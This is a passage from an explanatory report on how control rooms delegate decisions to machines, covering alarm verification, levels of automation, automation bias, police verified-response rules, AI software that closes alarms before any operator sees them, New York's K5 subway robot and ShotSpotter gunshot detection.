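# Autonomous systems, first responders and control rooms: who decides when machines help to guard and respond

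## What a control room hands over to a machine, and the ideas needed to judge it

A control room, or operations centre, is a staffed room where alarms, calls and video arrive and from which people or machines go out to deal with them. Police, fire and ambulance services run control rooms, as do armies, power companies and private security firms. First responders are the police officers, firefighters and medics who travel to an emergency. For most of the twentieth century, control-room equipment carried messages and kept records while people made the judgements. Software now filters out alarms before anyone looks at them, picks out weapons in camera footage and ranks emergency calls. Drones fly to an address ahead of the patrol car, and some remotely operated machines can injure or kill.

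Each of these changes is a delegation, in which a machine or a person elsewhere takes over a decision or action that used to be someone else's. Usually only part of the work is delegated. A company that lets software sort its alarms may still require a person to ring the police, and a drone that flies itself may carry a camera that only a pilot can point. To judge an installation, one has to know which parts of the work have been delegated. Most of the terms for describing this come from engineers and psychologists who studied cockpits, power stations and undersea robots. Philosophers added terms for discussing blame. An ordinary burglar alarm shows how both sets of terms are used.

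### One alarm, from sensor to calling off

In an invented example with illustrative times, something warm crosses the loading bay of a warehouse on an industrial estate at 2.14 in the morning. An infrared detector on the wall, which responds only to moving heat, picks it up. Within about three seconds the signal reaches an alarm receiving centre, the security industry's name for its control room. BSI's *Monitoring and Alarm Receiving Centre* (2023), the British edition of the European standard, defines such a centre as one whose staff receive alarms, process them and start a response at every hour of the day. Several parties have already played a part by this point. Kiwa's *Interpretation document MARC & ATSP*, guidance from a certification company, separates the installer of the alarm, the firm that transmits the signal and the centre that receives it, each under its own European standard.

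At the centre, software matches the signal to the customer's record and adds an entry to the operator's queue. She sees the site's name, the words "loading bay", the time, two keyholders' telephone numbers, the customer's instructions and a short video clip. The entry may wait, partly by design. NSI's *Technical Bulletin No 0050 Publication of BS EN 50518 2019* (2019) gives the European standard's definition of "alarm handling delay", which means holding an alarm and reviewing its status so that a customer who set it off by accident can cancel it before anyone calls the police. In this example, the hold lasts half a minute and nobody cancels the alarm.

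At 2.14 and forty seconds the operator opens the alarm. A ten-second clip shows a figure in a dark jacket beside the warehouse's roller door, facing away. She plays it twice, switches to the live picture, which is empty, and rings the first keyholder, who does not answer. The check takes a minute and a half. This is called verification, which means that a person checks a machine's alert before anyone goes to the scene. IPVM's *Video Alarm Verification Guide* describes the same routine at American centres, where operators review the video attached to each alarm. If the alarm is valid, they call the police or take whatever other step the contract prescribes. If not, they ignore it.

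The operator decides to ask for the police, but she has no power to send them. She telephones the police control room, where a call-taker types her report into the computer-aided dispatch system, which logs emergency calls, ranks them and helps assign units. The call-taker knows only what the operator tells them. The American alarm industry has devised a common scale for this handover. The Monitoring Association's *TMA-AVS-01 Standard for Public Safety* sets out its five levels, from no call for service up to a confirmed threat to life. The warehouse would be a Level 2, which means a person is probably or certainly present with unknown intent. When Elizabeth Parks described the scale in *Industry Turns to Technology*, every system that used it still had a person review the data.

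A patrol car sets off at 2.19 and arrives at 2.31. At 2.24 the keyholder rings back to say the figure is a lorry driver who came early for a trailer. The operator now has to cancel the call-out, so she telephones the police, the call-taker finds the incident, and a dispatcher radios the car. The cancellation has to pass through every step the alarm did, and if it stalls at any of them, the officers will walk up to a lorry driver in the dark expecting a burglar.

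A machine could take over almost any of these steps. Kiwa's diagram of the alarm chain already splits into human and non-human intervention after verification.

### Levels, stages and the case against levels

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people, and engineers once used such lists to divide work between them. People were thought better at judgement and inductive reasoning, and machines at reacting quickly and applying force smoothly. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, considers the lists well out of date, because sensors and computers now outperform people at many of the tasks Fitts gave to people.

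Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, had by then supplied a replacement. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied undersea vehicles controlled from the surface and graded the ways to divide work between human and computer from one to ten. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was a response to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. The table paraphrases the ten levels and applies each to the same decision, whether to call the police to the warehouse.

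| Level | What the computer does | At the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator watches the cameras and decides alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists ignore, ring keyholder, send guard, call police |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen leaves "ring keyholder" and "call police" |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends "call police" |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The operator clicks and the software places the call |
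| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The software calls after twenty seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The call goes out and a notice appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The operator finds the call if she opens the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | A notice appears for some calls and not for others |
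| 10 | Acts and takes no account of the person | The call goes out with no notice and no way to intervene |

In a control room, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. If the operator has gone to fetch a coffee, a level 5 system waits for her approval, while a level 6 system goes ahead because she isn't there to stop it.

The scale grades a single decision, but the warehouse alarm involved several. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the warehouse, a machine gathered nearly all the information, software and the operator shared the analysis, and people chose the action and carried it out. Automating more of the analysis can take decisions away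 from the operator even if choosing the action formally remains her job. Suppose the company now buys a program that examines every clip and discards those without a human figure. The operator then decides only how to respond to the remaining alarms, and each alarm the program discards is in effect a decision to send nobody.

Parasuraman and colleagues held that how far a designer should automate each stage depends on what automation does to the operator, since in their view it changes human work as well as replacing it. Their main tests are mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, followed by reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

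The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many military studies of "levels of autonomy". Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), told the Pentagon to abandon the levels. The Board argued that a mission consists of many functions running at once, some of which need a person's approval while others do not, so a system can be at several levels at the same moment and at different ones an hour later. It also found that programmes that made reaching higher levels their goal concentrated on the machine and neglected the person working with it. The resulting systems performed well in expected situations but badly in others, and commanders had to find extra staff to compensate. The Board also linked more autonomous platforms to new kinds of failure, some of which had led to deaths from friendly fire.

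In place of levels the Board proposed to look at any design from three sides. One view runs up the chain of command, from the operator of a single vehicle through the team leader to the mission commander, and records at each rank which mental tasks fall to a computer and which to a person. A timeline view does the same for the start, middle and end of a mission, because the right division changes as conditions and available time change. The last view lists what the designer gives up in exchange for each gain:

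- precise results in familiar situations against resilience in strange ones
- efficiency against thoroughness
- central against distributed action
- local against global views
- short-term against long-term goals

Software tuned to typical burglaries will sort the alarms they trigger very well, but may fail on the first alarm that looks different.

In *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, Robin Murphy applied the framework she had helped to write as co-chair of the Board's task force to the 2021 collapse of the Champlain Towers South building in Surfside, Florida. Squads from several agencies made about 600 drone flights there for live views, mapping, structural analysis and public information. Only the mapping flights were autonomous, and people still had to process the images by hand. The squads chose drones that were reliable and easy to carry, fly and recharge over the one with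 the most advanced obstacle avoidance. Murphy concluded that flying was easy but turning the data into something others could quickly use was hard. Knowing the aircraft's level of autonomy would have been of little use to a rescue commander.

The objection is only partly fair to Sheridan, who never meant the scale as guidance for design. The Board blamed popularised versions of his work. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, raised a more practical problem, that different writers' levels rarely agree. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, noted a standing criticism that bears directly on control rooms: a level does not identify who is responsible for the outcome. The ten levels are still useful for describing one decision at one moment, but the four stages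 work better for a whole control room.

### A person in the loop, and a person in control

Military writers use fewer terms. The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, thinking and acting that an automated system repeats. The glossary in *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (Pilling, 2015), a review for the Australian defence department, defines three human roles in relation to it. A human in the loop must approve significant actions before the machine takes them. A human on the loop oversees a machine that acts without prior approval, and can countermand a bad decision. When the human is out of the loop, nobody oversees the machine's decisions. The operator is in the loop at level 5 in the table and on the loop at level 6.

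Both phrases describe a person's role in the procedure without specifying whether the person can judge anything from that position. Forty years of research give three reasons to doubt that they can.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence should outweigh it. The founding experiment is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Volunteers did a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and others with only the instruments. The volunteers without the aid monitored better. Those who had it missed events that the aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be correct. An alarm operator can make both errors. She may never look at the side gate because no alert came from there, or she may call the police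 because the screen reads "person detected" although the clip shows a fox. Researchers have since run similar experiments with people who handle emergency calls.

Loss of awareness has a different cause, which is that watching is a poor way to stay informed. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can worsen the problems with its human operator. The designer automates the routine work and leaves the operator to handle abnormal conditions, which are harder and which she now gets less practice in handling. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their volunteers solved navigation problems with help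 from an expert system. When it failed, people who had only watched it work understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber explored intermediate levels of automation as a remedy, on the theory that a person who keeps part of the task also keeps track of it.

Time pressure also changes how people decide. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had people choose between gambles under deadlines of different severity. People mostly worked faster under a moderate deadline, but under a severe one they looked at less of the information and switched to simpler rules. The numbers from these laboratory gambles do not carry over to a control room, but the direction is worrying for any design that gives an operator twenty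 seconds to veto the machine, because the simplest rule for a hurried operator is to accept what the screen recommends.

### Why an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms

A false alarm is an alert for an event that is not happening. The figure that matters to whoever receives the alerts is precision, the share of them that are true:

precision = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

Precision depends as much on how often the event occurs as on the detector. In an invented example, a company's cameras record a million clips of movement in a year, and 100 of them show an intruder. The rest show cats, headlights and staff. The detector is accurate by ordinary standards, flagging 99 per cent of the intruders and wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the other clips. It therefore produces 99 true alerts and, from the other 999,900 clips, 9,999 false ones. Precision is 99 ÷ 10,098, or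 just under 1 per cent, which means about 101 of every 102 alerts are false.

Even if the detector caught all 100 intruders, precision would still be about 1 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 9 per cent. Having an operator verify the alerts helps more. If the false-positive rate stays at 1 per cent but an operator passes on 95 per cent of the true alerts and stops 95 per cent of the false ones, the police receive about 94 true calls and 500 false ones. Precision rises to 16 per cent, but about five in six calls are still false.

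An operator who sees a hundred false alerts for every true one reasonably learns to expect the next to be false, and may dismiss a real intruder. If 99 per cent of alerts are true, she learns to expect the next to be true, which encourages automation bias. A vendor's claim of "99 per cent accuracy" therefore means little to a control room unless it also knows how often the event occurs and how many alerts each operator has to clear in an hour.

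### Who answers for the result

Suppose the cancellation never reaches the patrol car, and the officers injure the lorry driver. The detector worked as designed, the software firm met its specification, the operator followed her instructions, and the officers acted on what they had heard. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, describes this kind of chain, in which designers, data scientists, managers, lawmakers and operators can each plausibly blame someone else.

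Philosophers have used the term "responsibility gap" since Andreas Matthias introduced it in 2004 to describe cases where nobody can fairly be blamed for some of a machine's actions. He argued that we blame people for what they could foresee and control, but a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory behaves in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can foresee. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because neither the programmer nor the commander can fairly answer for choices the machine was built to make for itself, and punishing the machine makes no sense.

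The argument is strongest for machines whose behaviour is unpredictable, but much control-room equipment is predictable. An infrared detector, for example, does not learn. In the warehouse case the problem is the number of organisations involved. That problem is older, and contracts and courts can partly fix it, for example by making a company pay whether or not anyone was at fault. Longo cites Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who distinguish four gaps in responsibility. One is that nobody is to blame. The other three could remain even if a police force compensated the driver in full: nobody can explain the decision to the people it affected, the public gets no account from its own institutions, or nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

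Blame can also fall on the person nearest an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but Elish observed that the person near an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Her cases included the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447. The operator who "approved" an alert in four seconds, with ninety more in her queue, is an obvious candidate for such blame. Longo, citing Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, adds that requiring a human in the loop can make matters worse by encouraging rubber-stamping and moving responsibility from designers and institutions to front-line staff.

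Meaningful human control is the best-known attempt at a positive standard. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a philosophical account of it in 2018, with two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in its design or use properly understands what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for what it does. A dispatch system that keeps sending officers after the keyholder has explained why the lorry driver is there fails on tracking, however many people approved the original call. It fails on tracing if nobody at the alarm company knows why the program discards certain clips.

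The standard's merit is that it requires more than a button. European law now also requires human oversight of AI used in emergency dispatch. But Longo objects that theories of this type tend to equate responsibility with control, and so assume a person who can always intervene deliberately and with full knowledge of the situation. Few operators can do that at 2.14 in the morning. Longo would ask instead whether the organisation keeps its staff able to notice reasons, act on them within their role and learn from fair review afterwards. The objection is convincing as a description of people at work, but somebody still needs the power to stop a machine. Longo's own list of what effective oversight requires, taken from Sarah Sterz and colleagues, begins with the power to change the outcome, followed by access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions.

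### Five questions for every case

1. **What does the machine decide?** The answer has to cover all four stages, and it includes the alerts that software discards as well as those it passes on.
2. **What does a person decide?** A signature counts for little unless the person sees evidence other than the machine's own conclusion and can refuse without penalty.
3. **How long does the person have?** The clock starts when the evidence appears on the screen and stops when the action can no longer be undone. Time spent on other alerts comes out of the same allowance.
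4. **Who can stop the action?** It may be the operator, a supervisor, the responder at the scene or nobody, and a stop that does not reach the people or machines already on their way is not a stop.
5. **Who answers for the result?** Somebody may owe compensation, somebody may deserve blame and somebody owes the public an explanation, and these need not be the same person or even the same organisation.

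## Private alarm centres: software that decides which alarms a person sees

A monitored burglar alarm sends its signal to a private company, which decides whether to call the police. American firms call the company's control room a central station. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020), in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response*, describe the usual routine. When a signal arrives, an operator telephones the premises. If nobody answers, or the person who answers cannot give the agreed code, the operator calls the police.

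Large companies may watch their own buildings instead, from a global security operations centre (GSOC). Farronato (2026) writes in *Autonomous GSOC* that the duties of these centres include checking alarms against video, controlling doors and gates, sending guards, and tracking storms or unrest that might affect a site. Farronato is head of marketing at Ambient.ai, which sells software to these centres.

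### Why police began to ask for proof

American police find no crime at 94 to 99 per cent of the burglar alarms they attend, according to Blackstone and colleagues. These visits make up 10 to 20 per cent of calls to the police. Each takes a dispatcher about 11 minutes and two officers usually 20 minutes. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing puts the share of true alarms at 2 to 6 per cent. Faulty sensors and owners who forget to enter their code cause most false alarms, though one British study traced 30 per cent of alarms to insects and 10 per cent to pets.

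Under the city code quoted in Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*, an alarm can count as false if the officer finds no evidence of a crime, or if the alarm company cancels the call before anyone arrives. If a burglar ran from the siren and left no evidence, the alarm could therefore be recorded as false, and nobody knows how often this happens.

Some police forces have replied with "verified response", sending no officers to a burglar alarm until somebody has confirmed a break-in or attempted break-in. Salt Lake City adopted the rule by ordinance on 1 December 2000. Before then, officers took up to 40 minutes on average to reach an alarm, and the city police department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001) records that they were growing complacent about what they would find. Under the ordinance, a private guard goes first, usually for a fee of $35. The guard must obey traffic rules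 and should not confront an intruder unless a life is in danger. If there are signs of a break-in, the police treat the call as top priority. Officers still go directly to panic, robbery and duress alarms, which people set off on purpose.

| Year | Police responses to alarms | Dispatch to arrival, most urgent calls (min:sec) | Burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10,542 | 10:03 | 2,831 |
| 1999 | 8,236 | 9:02 | 2,244 |
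| 2000 | 9,439 | 12:04 | 2,169 |
| 2001 | 898 | 11:12 | 2,209 |
| 2002 | 803 | 5:32 | 2,512 |
| 2006 | 473 | 4:34 | 2,244 |

The fall in alarm responses follows directly from the rule. Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* estimates that the rule freed 8,482 officer hours in the first year. The rule's effect on other emergencies is harder to establish. Journey times halved, but only in the second year and from an unusually slow starting point. Highway rebuilding may also have shortened them. But the city had fewer patrol officers after 2000, which should have made journeys slower.

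The burglary figures are even weaker evidence, because the large drop came before the ordinance. Blackstone and colleagues estimate that the policy was associated with 26 per cent fewer burglaries, by comparing Salt Lake City with a "synthetic" version of it, a weighted blend of other cities that matched its earlier record. They do not claim that the policy caused the difference. The published figures also do not count burglaries that a guard drove past and missed.

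Results elsewhere depended on how strictly each city applied the rule. Over two years, false alarms reported to the police fell by 97 per cent in Milwaukee but by only 7 per cent in Broomfield, Colorado, where officers could still choose to attend and the city rarely fined anyone.

Seattle followed much later. Its 911 centre took about 13,000 burglar alarm calls from monitoring companies in 2023, and fewer than 4 per cent led to an arrest or a crime report. Since 1 October 2024 its police have required supporting evidence such as video, audio or an eyewitness, according to the City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring*. The alarm trade objected. Margulies (2025), in *Seattle's Lesson on Verified Response*, complained that the police gave less than a month's warning to an industry with 65,000 customers in the city, and held no public hearings. An earlier trade column, SecurityInfoWatch's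 *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, cited a poll in which only 10 per cent of Salt Lake City's voters felt better protected. That is a fair point about public confidence, but the poll didn't measure burglary.

Verified response also changes who determines whether an alarm is real. A patrol officer used to do this at the door, but now a guard, an operator or a program has to do it before police are sent.

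### A written scale for the evidence

The five-level scale applied to the warehouse alarm comes from ANSI/TMA-AVS-01, which also sets out what counts as evidence for each level. Most members of the committee that wrote the standard came from alarm and software companies, and the others included police and emergency dispatch representatives. The details below come from The Monitoring Association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024), a draft revision opened for public comment in May 2024. The association issued the revised standard that December.

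| Level | Evidence | What the centre does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The customer cancels, a contact says all is well, or video, sound or software confirms that there is no threat | Does not call the police |
| 1 | A sensor has tripped and nothing more is known | Tries the customer's contacts, then calls |
| 2 | An unidentified person is certainly or very probably there, with unknown intent | Tries the contacts, then calls |
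| 3 | There is a threat to property, such as broken glass or sounds of a likely crime | Tries the contacts, or calls at once if local rules and the site's instructions allow |
| 4 | There is a threat to life, such as a fight or a brandished weapon | Calls at once |

Every intrusion signal starts at Level 1 and moves up or down as information comes in. A customer's standing instructions alone cannot raise the level, so a jeweller can't get a faster response by asking the centre to treat every alarm as a robbery. Police forces decide how to respond to each level. Seattle police, for example, would not send anyone to a Level 1 alarm, because they require more than a tripped sensor.

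Suppose the back door of a closed pharmacy opens at 3.10 in the morning and trips its sensor, which creates a Level 1 alarm. Ten seconds later, software reports a person in a video clip that no operator has opened, and the draft accepts this as grounds for Level 2. The operator then opens the live picture and sees broken glass on the floor and a man behind the counter with a crowbar. The alarm is now Level 3, and local rules let her call the police immediately. She tells them the alarm level, the type of business and that the man has a crowbar. The draft's script for the call has a separate line for each of these. If a cleaner walks in and the man raises the crowbar at her, the alarm becomes Level 4. If the pharmacist rings to explain that he lost his keys and broke his own door, it drops to Level 0, and the operator has to try to cancel the police response.

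In this example a person saw the decisive picture, but the draft does not always require that. It lets software confirm a threat to life (Level 4), for instance by recognising a weapon, which has problems discussed in a later case. It also lets software confirm that there is no threat (Level 0), in which case nobody calls the police. The draft's stated aims include more arrests, safer officers and fewer false calls, but it presents no trial of whether scoring achieves them. The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* lists nine certified monitoring centres, including ADT and SimpliSafe.

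### What UL 1981 requires of the software

Central stations already had a standard for their software, UL 1981. Underwriters Laboratories published it as *Central-Station Automation Systems* (2014) and revised it in 2019. It covers the design, manufacture, implementation and support of systems that receive and process alarms, help with dispatch and keep records. UL 827, a companion standard for the central stations themselves, refers to UL 1981 for their automation software.

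*UL 1981, Central-Station Automation Systems*, a notice from the testing company Intertek, describes the 2014 edition's requirements by section. The system must support backup equipment, supervise it so that it is available when needed, and keep specified records. Other sections govern how the operator's station looks and handles signals, how people connect to the system remotely, and which alarm receivers work with it. SureView, a software company that builds to the standard, says the standard also governs how alarms reach the operator's screen, how the system ranks them, and which visual and audible signals announce them.

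These rules matter because a frozen screen in an alarm centre could hide a fire. They cover whether a signal arrives, whether the operator can see it and whether a record survives, but not whether a program was right to conclude that a clip shows an empty yard. A vendor's reference to UL 1981 is therefore no evidence that its software judges clips correctly.

### Alarms that no person opens

Security Magazine's *The Evolution of Automation in the Command Center* (2025), an article that SureView paid for, describes the company's "Virtual Operator", which uses generative AI to do much of a human operator's job. It takes an event from the queue, examines the recorded clip and live video, and describes what they show. It then works through the centre's written checklist and can send guards or emergency responders before it summarises and closes the event. Customers decide when it must pass an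 event to a person. In one suggested arrangement, it passes on every event in which it detects somebody and closes the rest itself.

Ambient.ai's software matches each door alarm with video of the same door, whereas older systems treat the two separately. If a sensor reports a forced door and the video shows nothing wrong, the software clears the alarm before an operator sees it. It can also detect when two people enter on one badge, which an ordinary door system records as a single normal entry. Farronato reserves police calls, evacuations and medical emergencies for people.

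Some machines speak to the people they find. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports that a patrol robot made by Daxbot told an onlooker in Tempe, Arizona, to leave the premises. Security firms that send drones to alarms may keep a person in charge of the loudspeaker. In ASIS International's *Beyond the Drone*, the president of one such firm says that each pilot oversees several aircraft, and that software picks out what needs attention before the pilot decides whether to speak to an intruder or call the police.

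Only the vendors have described how well the AI products work, and neither SureView's article nor Farronato's gives a rate of missed intruders. A buyer would need that figure most, because each closed alarm, like each discarded clip at the warehouse, is a decision to send nobody. An alarm that disappears from the queue but remains in the log sits at about level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The operator has no chance to object because she never knew about the alarm.

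A centre will also collect plenty of evidence about its false alarms but very little about the real ones its software dismisses. If the software sends the police to an alarm set off by a cat, an officer reports the mistake. But if it closes an alarm set off by a burglar, nobody discovers the break-in until the owner arrives in the morning. Even then, the centre learns of its mistake only if somebody connects the broken door with an alarm that the system marked as resolved.

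SureView's suggested safeguard has the same weakness. The program passes an event to a person if it detects somebody, so if it misses a burglar, it doesn't pass on the event. Customers can also set the program to take on more work as response times lengthen, so it closes more alarms when staff have the least time to check them.

### How a centre could find its misses

The 2024 draft of the scoring standard requires a centre to keep its records for at least 12 months. If software analysed a clip, the record must contain enough to reconstruct the analysis, such as the program's version number. If the centre later discovers a miss, it can look for other alarms that the same version closed. But the draft also lets a centre keep a written description or data about the event instead of the clip. This exception is meant for cases where the clip is hard to obtain later. If the program wrote "no person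 present" and nobody kept the clip, a reviewer cannot check whether the program was right.

At least every 90 days, the centre must also check a random sample of all the intrusion signals it received. The target is 10 per cent, with a minimum of 50 alarms and a maximum of 200. A sample of 200 should include at least 40 alarms at Level 2 or above, if there are that many.

In an invented example, software closes 90,000 alarms in a quarter, and one closure in every thousand hides a real intruder. That makes 90 misses. Even if all 160 remaining places in the sample went to automatic closures, the chance of finding at least one miss would be:

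1 − (1 − 0.001)^160 ≈ 0.15

So the review would probably find nothing. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one error, the centre would have to check about 3,000 closures. Finding one might change little, because the draft calls for corrective action only when fewer than 80 per cent of the sampled alarms pass. That threshold may help identify careless operators, but it is far too loose to detect rare, serious errors.

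A better check would be to draw a separate, much larger sample from the automatic closures, keep the original video, and show it to a reviewer who doesn't know the program's decision. The centre could also compare its closed alarms with burglaries that customers report later, or stage a break-in by paying someone to climb a fence at an agreed hour and seeing whether an operator is alerted. Staged break-ins can also test cameras that filter their own pictures on site. Such a camera may never send the centre a signal, so a sample of received signals can't include what it missed.

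### The robot in the Times Square subway station

The best-known American trial of a patrol robot delegated less to the machine than software that sorts alarms does, although patrol robots look more independent. In September 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, introduced the K5, a 420-pound wheeled robot that the city had leased from the Californian company Knightscope. According to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Makes Public Safety-Related Announcement* (2023), the robot would work in the Times Square subway station from midnight to six in the morning for two months and stay off the platforms. It would spend the first two weeks mapping the station. A button on the robot connected passengers to a live person.

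The NYPD policy *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023) describes what the K5 did on its own. The robot followed a pre-programmed route, steered around obstacles and alerted staff to dangerously high temperatures. It recorded video, which the department kept for 30 days, but it used neither facial recognition nor video analytics, so it could not pick out a suspicious person. In terms of the four stages, the robot gathered information and left the analysis to people, except for heat and obstacles. Adams's transit chief called it an addition to the station's existing camera network.

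The robot also needed guarding. The mayor's office had promised that one police officer would accompany it throughout the trial, but Sommerfeldt reported in *NYPD 'robocop' no longer patrolling following end of pilot program* that two had to be with it at all times. Adams said the robot would patrol alone after the trial, but it never did. A security officer quoted in Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* rarely saw it away from its charger.

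Adams advertised the price as $9 an hour, below the minimum wage. Officials had earlier said a seven-month contract would cost about $12,250, which comes to between $9 and $10 an hour for six hours a night. But the robot patrolled for only two months. If the city paid the full sum, each scheduled hour cost about $33, not counting the wages of the officers who accompanied it. The mayor's spokesman would not disclose what the city had paid.

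The trial ended in early December 2023 and the K5 went into a storeroom at the station. The spokesman gave no reason for leaving it there and said that the city was considering another location. City leaders later did not answer questions about why they had not renewed the programme. Without a published measure of the robot's results, it is hard to say whether it failed at its job or was never given a clear job to do.

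The police also wrote in their policy that they knew of no health and safety issues with this class of equipment. But in 2016 a Knightscope robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre had rolled over a toddler's foot. The company called it a freak accident and said that the child had run into the machine. City investigators, whose testimony appears in citymeetings.nyc's *Findings on Digidog and other surveillance technologies from 2023 report* (2025), concluded that the policy and its addenda had failed to disclose health and safety information about the K5.

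Other customers have given clearer reasons for stopping. 404 Media and its partner Proof News found at least 21 American security robot deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Dublin, Ohio, withdrew its Knightscope robot after less than ten months, in which it identified no crimes and led to no tickets or arrests. San Antonio's airport tried one for a month and found that it had trouble navigating and did not respond efficiently to door alarms. Knightscope has since bought a company that employs human guards.

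### Who decides to escalate

Vendors argue for "autonomous" centres mainly on grounds of volume. Farronato points out that a large company's cameras produce more video than its staff can watch, that most feeds go unwatched and that security workers change jobs often. Knightscope's *What is an Autonomous Security Force?* makes a similar case for having machines patrol and software rank alerts, while people verify the alerts and respond. The argument is good for cameras that nobody was watching, where software that catches half the intruders is an improvement, but weaker for alarms that an operator used to open. For those alarms, the software has to do better than an operator who may be tired and have already opened many false alarms, and the vendors have published no comparison of the two.

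In April 2026 the Security Industry Association, an American trade body, published the opposing case in a guest post that it does not necessarily endorse. In *Responsible AI in Security*, Matusek argues that software is good at recognising patterns and finding footage but poorly suited to high-stakes decisions in uncertain situations. Matusek would leave people to decide whether to call the police, order an evacuation or open a door in an emergency, since they remain responsible for the outcome. Matusek directs AI strategy at Genetec, another company in the industry, and offers no trial data either.

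The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Farronato and Knightscope also want people to handle escalation, and of the products described here, only SureView's offers automatic dispatch of emergency responders. The disagreement is harder to resolve for alarms that software closes before an operator sees them. Matusek's rule leaves the decision to call the police to the operator, but only for alarms that reach her, so a program that closes an alarm first has already decided not to call them.

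Alarm companies have a financial incentive to close alarms. Seattle bills the company when officers attend a false alarm, but not when software dismisses a real one, because there is no police call to bill for. Farronato suggests measuring success by the percentage of events cleared automatically. A centre could raise that figure by closing more alarms, whether or not they were real.

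## Gunshot detection: microphones that send police to a street corner

ShotSpotter is a network of street microphones that detects bangs across whole neighbourhoods and alerts the police to those that sound like gunfire. Its American maker, which changed its name from ShotSpotter to SoundThinking in April 2023, sells it to cities by the square mile. As with a burglar alarm, a private firm decides which signals reach the police. But nobody in the neighbourhood can cancel the alert by entering a code, and officers who respond expect to meet someone with a gun.

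### From the bang to the patrol car

The company installs about 20 microphones per square mile, according to *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024), a study funded by the US National Institute of Justice. When several microphones pick up a sudden loud noise, software locates its source by comparing the time and angle at which the sound reached each one.

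An invented example shows how the timing works. Two microphones, A and B, stand 680 metres apart on a straight road, and sound travels at 340 metres a second. Both record a bang, B exactly one second after A. Nobody knows when the gun went off, but the sound must have travelled 340 metres further to B than to A. If the gun was on the road between them, its distances from A and B add up to 680 metres and differ by 340:

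distance from A = (680 − 340) ÷ 2 = 170 metres

The gun may have been off the road, though. The one-second gap fits every point on a curve that crosses the road 170 metres from A and bends back around A. Finding which point the shot came from requires a third microphone, C. Suppose C stands 408 metres due north of the crossing. A shot fired at the crossing would reach C 0.7 seconds after it reached A. If C records it only 0.5 seconds after A, the shot came from about 60 metres north of the road, perhaps from a back garden.

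Small timing errors matter little. An error of a twentieth of a second in the gap between A and B moves the crossing by 8.5 metres, and New York's contract allows an error of 25 metres. Street noise and closely packed buildings cause more trouble, and the company cited both as reasons it missed gunfire in Harlem.

The software also labels the sound as gunfire or something else. It dismisses some sounds by itself and sends others to the company's Incident Review Center. An employee there listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave and the number of microphones that picked it up, and confirms or changes the label. The company designed this review to take less than a minute. If the employee labels the sound as gunfire, the police receive the location, the number of shots, and any sign of several shooters or an automatic weapon.

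This check is weaker than the one at the warehouse, where the operator could look at live video and ring a keyholder. The reviewer has only the sound and measurements taken from it, and cannot see the street or ask anyone there. The reviewer also works for the firm that sells the system. Until the company opened its review centre in 2011, police departments checked the sounds themselves. Neither of the city audits described below reports how often reviewers overrule the machine.

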